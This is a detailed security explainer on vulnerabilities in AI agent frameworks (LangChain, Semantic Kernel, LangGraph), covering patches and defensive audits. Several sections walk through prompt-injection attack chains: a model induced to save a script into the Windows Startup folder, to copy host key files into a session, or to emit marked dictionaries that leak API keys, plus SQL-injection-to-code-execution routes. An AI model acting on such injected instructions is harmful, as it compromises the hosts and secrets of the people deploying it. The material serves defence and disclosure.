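A vector store can also run an attacker's code before anyone has searched it, because of the format of its saved file. Building a store takes time because a model has to convert every document into a list of numbers, so developers usually save the result and load it again when the application restarts.

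LangChain's integration with FAISS, Meta's similarity-search library, saves a store as two files. One holds the numerical index. The other, which LangChain writes in Python's pickle serialization format, holds the documents and a table that links each position in the index to its document.

A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. To restore a date, the file specifies the date type and the year, month and day, and Python calls that type with those arguments. A file can specify other functions in the same way, including ones that run commands. Python carries out the instructions while it reads the file, so checking the finished object is too late to stop them. Python's documentation warns developers to unpickle only data they trust.

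The attacker must get a file onto the machine or alter one already there, but needs no prompt injection or access to the running agent. A developer might download a ready-made index of public documents from a stranger, or an application might load its index from shared storage that too many people can write to. The code runs once, when the application loads the index, and has all the application's permissions. With Semantic Kernel's filter, the hostile text instead arrives in a search.

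In 2024 LangChain changed its FAISS loading function to open a saved store only if the developer sets allow\_dangerous\_deserialization to True. A second function, which loads a store from bytes already in memory, initially lacked this check, a vulnerability tracked as CVE-2024-5998. LangChain later added the check to that function too.

Like the setting LangChain introduced for components that run Python, this one leaves the danger unchanged. Developers also have to turn it on for harmless tasks, such as loading an index their own application saved an hour earlier. People who type the same setting every time are likely to stop thinking about it, and it will still be on when someone later points the application at a downloaded file.

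Python also lets a developer restrict pickle to an allowlist of types, so that a file can rebuild documents and dictionaries but can't call anything else. A format such as JSON would avoid the problem more thoroughly, since it can store text, numbers and a table of positions without instructions that call functions. For an index from an outside source, the safest choice with the existing integration is to obtain the original documents and rebuild it, though this takes the computing time that the saved file was meant to save.

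## Semantic Kernel: a file-transfer function offered to the model by mistake

Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs Python written by a model, as LangChain's PALChain did, but the plugin sends the code to an isolated session in Microsoft's cloud. The researchers who got past the hotel finder's filter (CVE-2026-26030) found that an attacker could still put a program on the computer running the agent (CVE-2026-25592). The .NET edition marked a helper function for copying files as a tool for the model, and the model could choose where on that computer to save the copy.

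### How files get in and out of the session

The plugin, SessionsPythonPlugin, runs code in Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions. According to Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*, the service is meant for untrusted code, including code from a language model, and isolates each session using Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtual machine software. Each session has its own file system, and code running there can't open files on the host, the machine where the agent's process runs.

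Files have to cross that boundary when, for example, a user asks for a chart of monthly sales:

1. The application uploads a file of sales figures from the host to the session.
2. The model writes Python that draws the chart, and the plugin runs it in the session, which saves the result as chart.png.
3. The application downloads chart.png to a folder on the host and shows it to the user.

The upload and download functions run on the host because they have to open files there, and each takes a host path as a parameter. In an example from Microsoft's *Sessions Python Plugin Migration Guide 2025*, the developer's code calls the upload function with a path the developer typed in. The functions are safe without a path check when used this way, since no outsider influences the path.

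Reduced to its essentials, the .NET download function looked like this:

```csharp
[KernelFunction]
public async Task DownloadFileAsync(string remoteFileName, string localFilePath)
{
    byte[] data = await FetchFromSession(remoteFileName);
    File.WriteAllBytes(localFilePath, data);
}
```

The mistake is the first line, an attribute (a label that other code can read) that makes Semantic Kernel describe the function and its parameters to the model. The model could then set `localFilePath` to any text, and the last line of the function wrote the file there without checking the path.

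### From a written file to running code

Microsoft describes an attack with two injected instructions. The first makes the model create a script inside the session, where it can't affect the host. The second makes the model call the download function to save the script in the host's Windows Startup folder. Windows runs whatever is in that folder when the user next signs in, so the script then runs on the host.

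An attacker who can write any file to any path can add or replace a file that the computer runs automatically, then wait for it to run. Such files include those in startup folders, scheduled jobs, the settings scripts that a command shell reads when it opens, and the program files that an application loads each time it starts.

What an attacker can do with this depends on the host. The agent's process can write only where its user account has permission, so an account limited to a single data folder leaves the attacker few options. A script in a Startup folder does nothing on a server where nobody signs in. In an assessment dated 9 February 2026, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), CISA rates the technical impact as "total" but lists no exploitation and classes the attack as not automatable.

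Microsoft calls this a sandbox escape, although the code in the session never broke through the boundary. The host process requested the file through the service's normal interface and saved it on the host. Azure rejects session paths that contain "..", the notation for moving up one folder, but it checks only paths inside the session and does not control where the host saves the file. A stronger virtual machine would not have prevented this. A sandbox's security also depends on the functions that carry data across its boundary, so they need review too.

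### Reading files from the host

The upload function had the reverse problem in both the .NET and Python editions. It accepted any path on the host, so an attacker could use prompt injection to copy a password file or a private login key into the session. Code in the session could then read the file and print its contents into the conversation. An attacker chatting with a public agent would see the contents, but one who had planted the instructions in a web page would need another way to get them out, such as a second tool that sends messages.

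Although reading a file doesn't run code on the host, a stolen key may let the attacker log in to that machine or another one without waiting for a restart or a sign-in.

### The repair

Microsoft made two changes to the download function. One was to remove the attribute, so Semantic Kernel no longer offers the function to the model and the model can't call it. This protects applications as soon as their owners upgrade, without any configuration, and stops the Startup folder attack at the second instruction. Developers can still call the function from their own code.

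The second change protects those developers. An application might build the destination path from a file name that a user or a model supplied, and removing the attribute does nothing about that. Microsoft therefore added a check that first resolves the path to its full form and then compares it with a list of permitted directories. If the only permitted directory is `/srv/agent/files`, a correct check gives these results:

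| Path supplied | Full form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `/srv/agent/files/chart.png` | `/srv/agent/files/chart.png` | Permitted |
| `/srv/agent/files/may/../chart.png` | `/srv/agent/files/chart.png` | Permitted |
| `/srv/agent/files/../notes.txt` | `/srv/agent/notes.txt` | Refused |
| `/srv/agent/files-old/chart.png` | `/srv/agent/files-old/chart.png` | Refused |

The third path begins with the name of the permitted directory, so a program that compared the text before resolving the path would allow it. The fourth would pass even after resolution if the program compared only the opening characters, because "files-old" begins with "files". The program has to compare whole folder names.

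Miggo's *CVE-2026-25592* names `Path.GetFullPath` in .NET and `os.path.realpath` in Python as the functions that resolve the paths. Only the Python function follows symbolic links, which are file-system entries that redirect to another location, so in .NET a link inside the permitted directory could still lead outside it. The gap is small because an attacker would first have to get such a link created, but it is a good reason to give the agent a directory that nothing else writes to.

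Microsoft and Miggo seem to disagree about what happens if a developer upgrades without configuring anything. Microsoft describes the new upload protections as "opt-in", which could mean that uploads continue unchecked until the developer turns the protections on. In Miggo's reading of the patch, file operations stay off until the developer sets `EnableDangerousFileUploads` to true and lists the permitted directories. The setting's name fits Miggo's reading better, at least for uploads. Developers can avoid relying on either account by setting both directory lists and then trying to transfer a harmless file from outside them.

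Developers can easily miss protections that they have to turn on. In the Python release that added the directory list, Microsoft also added an optional restriction on which program modules another part of Semantic Kernel could load. It later made the restriction the default, explaining that it had been "only active if developers discovered and configured it."

For developers who can't upgrade, GitHub's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), suggests a function invocation filter, which is code that the developer writes and Semantic Kernel runs around each function call. The filter can refuse any upload or download whose host path isn't on an allowlist, provided it resolves the path before checking it.

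As with the vector store flaw, owners also need to look for attacks made before the upgrade, here by searching the places from which the machine starts programs automatically.

### Affected versions

| Edition | What the model could do | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| .NET | Write to any host path through download, and read host files through upload | 1.71.0 |
| Python | Read host files through upload | 1.39.3 |

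This table follows Microsoft's account of the two flaws. Miggo reports that the download flaw also affects the Python edition. GitHub's advisory lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected, but its title mentions only .NET, so Python users could overlook it. NewReleases confirms that version 1.39.3 added the directory list. Python users need at least version 1.39.4 anyway because of the vector store flaw.

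OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) lists every earlier version of the Python package as affected, back to 0.0.1. That range is probably too wide, since Microsoft's guide to the sessions gives 0.9.8 as the first version that works with them.

The .NET records differ on which version contains the fix. Snyk's *Directory Traversal Affecting microsoft.semantickernel.core package* (2026) lists 1.70.0 as safe, and the change list in NewReleases' *github microsoft/semantic-kernel dotnet-1.71.0* doesn't mention the fix, so it may already have been in 1.70.0. Microsoft and GitHub both give 1.71.0, which makes that version the safer choice. The advisory's text names the package Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core, but its list of affected packages has Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core, so an owner should check both.

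The vulnerability has a severity score of 9.9, and NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026) classifies it as path traversal (CWE-22). That classification groups it with ordinary path errors, such as the flaw in LangChain's code for loading prompt files, and omits the attribute that exposed the function to the model.

### How a function becomes a tool

In Semantic Kernel, two people usually decide which functions a model may call. Dev Leader's *How to Create Custom Plugins for Semantic Kernel in C#* (2026) explains that a plugin is an ordinary class. The plugin's author marks some of its methods with the `KernelFunction` attribute, and the application developer adds the plugin to an agent and chooses which of the marked functions to advertise to the model.

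The easiest choice is to advertise every function to the model. A sample in Microsoft's *Function Choice Behaviors* adds three plugins, for weather, dates and location, and uses a setting called Auto with no restrictions, so the model receives every function in all three. A developer who added SessionsPythonPlugin this way just to run Python also gave the model the download function. The attribute that exposed that function was in Microsoft's code, where the developer had little reason to look.

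The developer also had good reason to trust the package. Microsoft (2025) had removed the "experimental" label from the package's API in May 2025, citing stable use in production.

The attribute works as a permission. It lets anyone whose text reaches the model influence when the function runs and which path it receives, both of which the developer's code would otherwise decide. The function's code stays the same, so its existing tests still pass, and a reviewer sees one added line that looks like documentation. The reviewer should examine that line as closely as a change that opens a function to the public internet, asking who can now supply each parameter and what the worst possible value would do.

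LangChain and LlamaIndex also connect to Azure's sessions, so their designs can be compared with Semantic Kernel's. LangChain's download function writes to any host path it receives without checking it, as Semantic Kernel's did. But LangChain presents the class to the model as a single tool for running Python, and the upload and download functions are ordinary methods that the model isn't shown. Prompt injection can't reach them through that tool unless a developer exposes them separately.

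In LlamaIndex, the choice is a list in the code. LlamaIndex's *Azure code interpreter* shows it:

```python
spec_functions = ["code_interpreter", "list_files"]
```

The PyPI description, *llama-index-tools-azure-code-interpreter*, labels these two functions as available to both the developer and the model, and upload and download as available to the developer alone. A reviewer can see every function offered to the model in one line of a list, whereas attributes are spread over a whole file. Someone can still add the wrong name to the list. LangChain's download function also lacked a path check, so both frameworks could write to any path, but only Semantic Kernel let the model choose it. This suggests that the attribute did more damage in Semantic Kernel than the missing check.

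### Auditing the tool list

A developer can find an accidental tool by looking at what the framework actually sends to the model. For another code interpreter, LlamaIndex shows a single line that prints the name of every available tool. A developer can turn the same idea into an automatic test:

```python
approved = {"code_interpreter", "list_files"}
offered = {tool.metadata.name for tool in tools}
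assert offered == approved
```

The test fails if an upgrade or a new plugin adds a tool, and somebody then has to decide whether the model should have it. The test is also worth running after the Semantic Kernel upgrade, because Microsoft describes removing the attribute only from the download function, so the model may still be able to call upload. For tools from an MCP server, the agent should repeat the comparison whenever it connects, since the server's operator can change the list after the application has passed its tests.

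The function name DownloadFileAsync sounds reasonable in a plugin that handles files, and only the function's parameters show that the caller can choose a location on the host. Cantina's *When prompt injection turns an AI agent framework into host-level code execution*, a post by a company that sells security testing, suggests asking which parameters the model's output affects, which functions can write files or run code, and which risky actions run without human approval. The developer should also record each tool's parameters in the test, so that a new path parameter on an old tool doesn't go unnoticed.

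If an agent needs to save files, the safest tool has no path parameter. The model can call the tool to save the chart, and the application can choose the folder and generate the file name, just as the pizza program takes the cart number from the user's session. The model still influences the file's contents, so nothing on the host should load or run programs from that folder.

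## LangChain Core: ordinary data mistaken for a trusted object

LangChain saves most of its objects as JSON, which holds only plain data, unlike the pickle files its FAISS stores use. To restore working objects such as chat messages from JSON, LangChain uses its own convention: a dictionary (a set of named values) with the key "lc" represents a LangChain object, which the loading function then builds. Until December 2025, LangChain saved an outsider's dictionary with the same key unchanged, so the loading function turned it into an object too.

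CVE-2025-68664, known as LangGrinch, is a flaw in langchain-core, the package on which the rest of LangChain is built. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found it.

### How LangChain marks its objects

A saved message from a model, with the text "Hello", looks like this:

```json
{"lc": 1,
 "type": "constructor",
 "id": ["langchain_core", "messages", "ai", "AIMessage"],
 "kwargs": {"content": "Hello"}}
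```

The type "constructor" means the loader should build an object. The id gives the location and name of the object's class, and kwargs holds the values to build it with. `dumps()` and `dumpd()` write this form, and `loads()` and `load()` read it. Unlike a pickle file, a record can't name an arbitrary Python function, because the loader accepts only classes from a list of trusted packages.

Another type, "secret", handles API keys. An object that calls a commercial model needs the provider's API key, but saving the key with the object would expose it in every copy. LangChain instead saves only the key's name, and the loader fills in the value. By default, the loader could read the value from environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to a program, where developers commonly keep API keys. This design is sensible as long as LangChain itself wrote the record.

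### One dictionary, saved and loaded

Suppose a shop's assistant stores customers' notes as dictionaries, and one customer submits a note with the same four entries as the message above. The patch changes what happens to it:

| Step | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| `dumps()` saves the note | It writes the note unchanged | It wraps the note: `{"__lc_escaped__": {...}}` |
| `load()` reads the saved text | It finds "lc" and looks up the class | It finds the wrapper and removes it |
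| The application gets back | A message object in which the model says "Hello" | The customer's original dictionary |

In the unpatched version, the saved note is identical to a genuine saved message, so no check in `load()` could tell them apart. They differ only during saving, when `dumps()` receives a message object for the genuine message and a plain dictionary for the note. According to LangChain's documentation page *load*, a customer who adds the wrapper to a note in advance gains nothing, because the contents still come back as plain data.

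Semantic Kernel's hotel filter had a similar problem with quotation marks. In both cases, the program didn't escape a symbol in the data that was reserved in the surrounding format. The filter, however, also failed on legitimate searches for L'Aquila. Ordinary dictionaries would hardly ever have "lc" set to 1 along with a suitable type and id, so normal use was unlikely to reveal LangChain's mistake.

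Security reviewers also missed the bug for two and a half years, according to Cyata (2025). Porat had been examining `load()`, the obvious place to look for a deserialization flaw, and had already worked out how to steal secrets if an attacker could control its input. The flaw that completed the attack was a missing line in the saving code. Porat told SiliconANGLE (2025) that this location makes the finding interesting.

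### Disclosure and the bounty

Porat reported the flaw on 4 December 2025 through Huntr, the platform that ran LangChain's bug bounty program, and LangChain acknowledged it the next day. Tokarev of Cyera independently reported it on 10 December, along with a file-path flaw in LangChain and a database flaw in LangGraph.

LangChain published its advisory and the patched versions on 23 December. Cyata gives the date as 24 December, probably because of time zones, since OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists the record as published at 22:47 UTC on the 23rd.

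LangChain paid Porat $4,000. Cyata, citing Huntr, reports that this was the project's largest bounty ever and that earlier ones had gone up to $125. Those may have been smaller because the bugs were less serious, but $125 gives an outside researcher little incentive to spend weeks reading a framework's core. Cyata notes that earlier research had focused on LangChain's tools and integrations and produced very few findings in the core library.

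### How model output reaches the loader

A model's reply in LangChain is a message object that contains more than text. Its `response_metadata` field holds details about the reply, and `additional_kwargs` holds extra data from the model provider. Both are free-form dictionaries. LangChain's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), describes these fields as the most common way in:

1. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the model include a marked dictionary in its reply.
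2. The dictionary ends up in one of the message's free-form fields.
3. The application streams the reply to a user's screen or writes it to a log, and an older LangChain function saves and reloads the data along the way.
4. The loader finds the marker and builds the object.

The developer never has to call `load()` for this to happen, and may not know that LangChain does.

The published demonstrations leave out the first two steps. The sample code in the advisory, like Tokarev's, passes a dictionary directly to `dumps()`. This proves that the saving and loading code was faulty but doesn't show how reliably an attacker could get a particular model to put such a dictionary into its metadata. An attacker wouldn't need the model to produce the dictionary if their own structured data reached the saving code, for instance through a web form that accepts JSON.

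The advisory lists 12 affected flows, which fall into a few groups:

| Source of the data | Affected flows |
|---|---|
| Live events and logs | `astream_events` version 1; `astream_log` |
| Conversation history | `RunnableWithMessageHistory` |
| Stores and caches | The in-memory vector store; caches in langchain-community; document stores made with two helper functions; `MultiVectorRetriever` with a byte store |
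| LangChain's online services | Prompts from the LangChain Hub; recorded runs loaded as chats; recorded runs passed to an evaluator |
| The developer's own calls | Saving untrusted data and then loading it; loading untrusted data directly |

All 12 end at the same loader. In most of them, the application reads back data that it, or another part of the LangChain system, saved earlier. That data may include text from customers, models and web pages. Saving the text doesn't make it more trustworthy, though it's natural to trust a file your own program wrote.

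Version 2 of `astream_events` doesn't use the faulty code. Cyata still advises owners to upgrade rather than try to show that none of the flows applies to them, because LangChain's internal behavior is too complex for a quick review to establish that.

### Stolen secrets and side effects

The theft of secrets is well demonstrated. If a developer sets an environment variable called COLOUR to "blue", saves a dictionary that imitates a secret record for COLOUR, and loads it in an unpatched version with the old default setting, LangChain returns "blue" instead of the dictionary. It returns the key to a company's model account in the same way.

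The attacker then has to get the value out of the server. This is easy if the application displays the loaded data or puts it back into a conversation the attacker can read. Porat also found a method that works when the attacker sees no replies. One of the permitted classes, which connects to Amazon's Bedrock model service, sends a web request as soon as a program creates an object of that class. The saved record can set the request's address and put a secret in the request, so the server sends the secret to the attacker.

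That method uses the flaw's other established effect, which lets an attacker create objects of permitted classes and choose their values. Creating an object runs its constructor. Most constructors on LangChain's list only store the values they receive, but some open network connections or work with files. The list limited which constructors could run, but those that ran had the application's full permissions. Porat had to search LangChain's packages for classes useful to an attacker, and suspects there are others.

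### Code execution through a template

The route to code execution is Jinja2, a language for text templates. When a program renders a Jinja2 template, it fills in the gaps, so "Dear {{ name }}" becomes "Dear Alice". Templates can also do calculations and call the methods of objects they receive. LangChain's class for prompt templates supports Jinja2 and was on the loader's list.

Loading such a template only creates the object. Its contents do nothing until the application renders it, and Porat found no way to make `loads()` do that. Porat suspected that a direct route existed and asked other researchers for leads. Without such a route, the attack works only if the application later renders the template. An application will almost certainly render a prompt it loads from a shared library, since prompts are meant to be rendered, but it is much less likely to render an object it finds in a message's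 metadata.

0xn3va's *Achieving remote code execution in LangSmith Playground using unsafe template formatting* (2025) describes an attack in which both steps took place. The Playground is a web page in LangSmith, LangChain's paid platform, where users try out prompts. Its server loaded templates from users' requests and then rendered them. Jinja2 ran in a sandbox mode that blocks access to dangerous attributes, but this mode checks only the operations written in the template, not what a permitted method does internally. The researcher passed in a LangChain message object that had inherited an outdated data-loading method that accepted pickle. The sandbox allowed the template to call this method, and pickle then ran the researcher's code.

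The researcher also stored a template in the LangSmith Hub, a library for sharing prompts, and the template ran code on the machine that downloaded and used it. Someone with a leaked LangSmith key could therefore have run code in a company's production application by changing a prompt it loads. LangChain tightened the Jinja2 sandbox within days of the report in November 2025. A few weeks later it undid that change and instead blocked Jinja2 templates from loading.

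No direct route appears to have become public since. The Exploit Database, a public collection of attack code, added an entry for this flaw on 29 April 2026 (Banyamer, 2026, *LangChain Core 1.2.4*). Its title describes remote code execution, but the script renders the template itself after loading it, so it relies on the step Porat had already identified. The script probably fails as published, because its template contains a Python lambda, which Jinja2 doesn't support.

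### How others describe the severity

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* makes a stronger claim than the finder did. It rates the flaw Critical and states that it "allows remote attackers to achieve arbitrary code execution", without mentioning the rendering step. The general description on the same page qualifies this with "potentially".

Red Hat's score describes the theft of secrets and doesn't support the stronger wording. Red Hat rates the damage as high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability. An attacker who can run any code on a server can usually also alter its data and shut it down, which would call for high ratings on all three.

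News reports were closer to the evidence. The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability* (2025) leads with stolen secrets and manipulated model responses, and presents code execution as a possible further outcome. Paganini's *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure* (2025) opens the same way. Microsoft's Defender researchers list stolen secrets, unintended objects and their side effects, but do not mention code execution.

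Tokarev compares the flaw to Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability in the logging library Log4j, which also treated a marker in users' text as an instruction. The mechanisms are alike, but LangGrinch is the weaker attack because it leads to code execution only if the application renders a template, which Log4Shell did not require.

The numerical scores also differ, with the CVE record and Red Hat giving 9.3 and NVD giving 8.2. They differ only on scope, which measures whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable software. A stolen key can give an attacker access to an account at a cloud or model provider, so the higher score seems more reasonable.

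After an attack, searching the server for unfamiliar programs could miss a theft that took only one outgoing web request. Microsoft recommends checking whether a Python process read sensitive environment variables or made unexpected connections right after an exchange with a model. An owner who suspects a theft also has to replace the keys that the process could read, as after an attack on Semantic Kernel's filter.

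### The changes in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5

LangChain repaired both release lines of langchain-core, with version 0.3.81 for the older and 1.2.5 for the newer. Besides adding the wrapper to `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, it changed three defaults in the loading functions:

- A new setting, `allowed_objects`, restricts which classes the loader may build. Its default, "core", covers classes in langchain-core, which excludes the Amazon class that Porat used.
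- `secrets_from_env` is now False, so the loader no longer reads environment variables unless a developer asks it to.
- A new check refuses Jinja2 templates.

The wrapper protects data that passes through LangChain's own saving functions. The defaults also help when an attacker writes the saved text directly, for example by altering a cache file, because that text never goes through `dumps()` and so is never wrapped.

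LangChain calls these breaking changes, meaning some existing applications will stop working until their developers adjust them. The advisory is unclear about how many. According to the advisory, saved objects for common commercial models, such as ChatOpenAI, will load as before, but those classes belong to separate packages that the "core" default leaves out. Developers who save such objects should test the upgrade before relying on it.

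LangChain's documentation at one point described the new default list as safe for simple data such as messages and documents. The current reference page, LangChain's *load*, labels that default, "core", as unsafe for untrusted data and offers a narrower option, "messages", that permits only chat messages. LangChain advises developers to treat a saved object as "executable configuration rather than plain text". A saved model object can include the address of the server it should contact, so anyone who edits that address controls where the application sends its requests. LangChain considers this correct behavior because the loader is meant to restore the configuration it receives.

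### The JavaScript counterpart

LangChain's JavaScript edition uses the same marker and had the same gap, in a method called `toJSON()`. GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025) reproduces the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2025-68665, which has a score of 8.6. The JavaScript loader can build only classes listed in its import maps, which the developer can extend, so LangChain saw no need for an `allowed_objects` setting. The option for reading secrets from the environment had no stated default but behaved as if it were on.

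The patch adds the wrapper and turns that option off. If a secret is missing, the loader now stops with an error instead of continuing with an empty value. It also refuses data nested more than 50 levels deep, because an attacker could otherwise crash the program with a huge number of nested dictionaries.

Hamza, writing for the security-training company SecDim, argues in *LangChain load() is basically eval()* (2026) that the patch closes one attack route but keeps the underlying design, in which the loaded text determines which objects the program builds and which secrets it looks up. The title exaggerates, since JavaScript's `eval()` runs any JavaScript it receives while `load()` builds only listed classes, but an attacker can still choose among them.

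Hamza proposes dividing the loader into three functions. The first would only check that the text is well formed. The second would check every class, secret and argument against a policy set by the developer. Only the third would build objects, using input that had passed both checks. For the "Hello" message, the policy could permit the message class with only its content argument and reject a record containing anything else. Hamza concedes that this would be a major rewrite. A simpler suggestion is to rename the function `dangerousLoad()`, after `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` in the web library React.

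### Further flaws in 2026

In May 2026 LangChain published another flaw in the same area, CVE-2026-44843, with a score of 8.2. Three of the original 12 flows (`astream_events` version 1, `astream_log` and `RunnableWithMessageHistory`) could still call the loader with `allowed_objects` set to "all", because LangChain's own code overrode the restrictive default from December.

According to OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), an application is exposed only if it accepts structured input such as JSON, passes nested dictionaries from it to LangChain without checking their shape, and uses one of the affected functions. A chat service that converts every message to a plain string is probably not exposed. If all three conditions hold, an attacker can insert false messages into the stored conversation history, and the model may later read them as part of its context.

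Pant describes a more damaging result in *CVE-2026-44843*. A single structured chat message could make the server build an object that sends the server's LangSmith key to an address the attacker chooses. The key gives write access to the company's prompts in the Hub, so the attacker could then change the instructions that the company's production applications load. In the title of *Bug 2481695 (CVE-2026-44843)* (2026), however, Red Hat mentions only information disclosure and damage to data integrity, a more measured description than it gave LangGrinch.

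The May release also fixed the December escaping. A mistake in the code that recognizes LangChain's secret markers had let some dictionaries supplied by attackers avoid the wrapper and come back as objects. Porat was again among those who reported the problem. An owner who installed only the December patch therefore still has weakened protection. LangChain is now retiring the three older functions and directing developers to newer ones.

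CVE-2026-45134 followed later that month, in the SDK that connects applications to LangSmith. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-45134*, when a developer downloaded a public prompt by owner name and prompt title, the SDK loaded it the same way as a prompt from the developer's own organization. A stranger controls the contents of a public prompt, including any model settings saved with it. MITRE's *LangSmith Client SDK* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.1.

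| Flaw | Software | Repaired versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68664 | langchain-core for Python | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| CVE-2025-68665 | @langchain/core for JavaScript | 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 |
| CVE-2025-68665 | langchain for JavaScript | 0.3.37 and 1.2.3 |
| CVE-2026-44843 | langchain-core for Python | 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 |
| CVE-2026-45134 | LangSmith SDK | 0.8.0 for Python, 0.6.0 for JavaScript |

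## LangGraph and LangChain: database queries and file paths built from untrusted text

LangGraph records what an agent has read, written and done, usually in a database. In late 2025, researchers found that an application could pass a user's text into the query that searches this record (CVE-2025-67644), and that LangGraph could run an attacker's code while reading the results. LangChain's prompt loader had a simpler flaw (CVE-2026-34070), which let a prompt configuration point to almost any settings file on the server.

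### What a checkpointer saves

LangGraph runs an agent as a series of steps called nodes. A checkpointer saves the agent's state after each round of steps. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the checkpoints of one conversation form a thread. According to LangChain's documentation, an agent with two nodes produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node.

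These copies let Alice return to her pizza order the next day. They also let an agent restart from its last completed step after a crash, or pause until a manager approves a refund.

SQLite is a small database stored in a single file. LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer saves each checkpoint as a row in a table, and *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) lists the table's columns. The `checkpoint` column holds the serialized state, `type` names its format, and `metadata` holds notes in JSON, such as `{"user_id": "alice", "step": 1}`.

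An application retrieves old checkpoints with `get_state_history()`, which can filter them by metadata. The function normally searches one thread, but it searches every thread if the developer leaves out the thread's identifier. LangChain suggests doing this for administration pages.

### A safe value next to an unsafe key

To apply a filter, the checkpointer writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Reduced to its essentials, the faulty code looked like this:

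```python
for key, value in filter.items():
    conditions.append(f"json_extract(CAST(metadata AS TEXT), '$.{key}') = ?")
    values.append(value)
```

For the filter `{"user_id": "alice"}`, the second line produces `json_extract(CAST(metadata AS TEXT), '$.user_id') = ?`. The question mark is a placeholder for "alice", which the database receives separately and never parses as SQL, so the apostrophe in a name like O'Brien doesn't break the query.

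The key has no such protection. An apostrophe in it, as in `driver's_id`, breaks the query just as the one in L'Aquila broke Semantic Kernel's hotel filter. An attacker can also craft a key that continues with valid SQL after the apostrophe.

Suppose a company lets its staff search their own conversations with an agent. The server takes Alice's name from her login and lets her add one condition of her own, such as step 3:

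```python
history = graph.get_state_history(
    config, filter={"user_id": logged_in_user, field: value})
```

LangGraph joins the two conditions with AND, so Alice should see only her own conversations. But she also chooses the field name, and she can craft one that adds an OR followed by a condition that is always true. The database then returns everyone's conversations.

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025) uses a weaker example, which Tokarev repeats. The example server takes one field and one value from the request and adds no condition of its own. Unless something else limits the search, an employee could ask for `user_id` "bob" and read Bob's conversations without injecting any SQL. The advisory partly concedes this, noting that people who can choose filter keys probably have legitimate access to the database already. That reasoning doesn't apply to a server that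 sets `user_id` itself and relies on it to keep users apart.

The repair, in version 3.0.1 of langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite, checks each key before using it. A check of this kind can be very short:

```python
if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z0-9_.-]+", key):
    raise ValueError("Invalid filter key")
```

A second placeholder would also work here, because SQLite accepts the path in `json_extract` as an ordinary value. Either way, the application should keep its own short list of searchable fields, because a well-formed key can still name a field that users should not be able to search.

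LangChain had already fixed the same mistake in the package's store, which holds longer-lived memories that several threads can share. NVD's *CVE-2025-64104* (2025), published on 29 October, records an SQL injection vulnerability in the store that was fixed in version 2.0.11. Wiz's *CVE-2025-64104* says the fix checks that keys contain only letters, digits, underscores, dots and hyphens. The checkpointer had no such check for another six weeks, including in version 3.0.0. Porat also found that both the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers pasted numbers, such as the maximum number of results, into queries. Python doesn't enforce declared types at runtime, so a parameter declared as an integer can receive text. LangChain changed this code too, though it doesn't class the result limit as a vulnerability.

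The Redis checkpointer had a related flaw, CVE-2026-27022. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) places it in the JavaScript package, which inserted both keys and values directly into its search queries.

### Saved state that calls functions

An agent's state can contain dates, messages and developer-defined objects, so the checkpointer has to serialize it. LangGraph normally uses MessagePack (msgpack), a binary format. Until version 3.0.0 of langgraph-checkpoint, it fell back to JSON if msgpack failed. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) describes how an attacker could use this fallback to run code (CVE-2025-64439).

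Msgpack can't encode an unpaired surrogate, which is one half of a two-part character code. If the state contained one, LangGraph saved it as JSON instead. Its JSON reader treated a dictionary with "lc" set to 2 and "type" set to "constructor" as an object to rebuild. LangChain Core's loader used a similar marker but built only classes from trusted packages. LangGraph's reader had no such restriction, so the dictionary could name any Python function and its arguments.

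The attack takes two steps. First, the application saves the attacker's dictionary along with a broken character. In the advisory's demonstration, the character comes from text the agent has fetched, so it doesn't have to arrive in the same message as the dictionary. Later, when LangGraph loads the thread to continue the conversation, it calls the function named in the dictionary. The attacker needs neither direct database access nor SQL injection.

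The attack works only if the application saves untrusted structured data. If it stores each customer message as one string, a dictionary typed into the chat stays text. An agent that saves parsed JSON from a web form or an outside service is at greater risk. Version 3.0.0 added an allowlist of types that can be rebuilt from saved data and stopped switching to JSON automatically.

### From a history search to running code

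Porat's attack, published on 11 June 2026, combines the filter flaw with CVE-2026-28277, a deserialization flaw in the msgpack reader. Combining the filter flaw with CVE-2025-64439 instead, as some accounts of LangGraph's flaws could suggest, would probably also have worked on versions older than 3.0.0, because an attacker who supplies a whole database row also chooses its format.

For objects that msgpack can't represent by itself, LangGraph saved a module name, a function name and an argument. When loading them, it ran this line:

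```python
return getattr(importlib.import_module(module), name)(argument)
```

The line rebuilds a price from "decimal", "Decimal" and "2.50". The saved data can also name a function that runs shell commands, as a pickle file can.

The attacker still has to get data of their own in front of this reader, and SQL's UNION operator makes that possible. UNION adds the results of a second query to those of the first, and the second query can consist of invented values:

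```sql
SELECT city FROM hotels UNION SELECT 'Atlantis'
```

This returns Atlantis along with the real cities, although the table contains no such hotel. The full attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends a history search with a crafted filter key to an application that passes the key to `get_state_history()`.
2. The key adds a UNION to the query, and the database returns an invented checkpoint among the real ones.
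3. LangGraph reads the invented row's `type`, finds msgpack, and passes the contents of its `checkpoint` column to the msgpack reader.
4. The reader calls the function named there, with the application's permissions.

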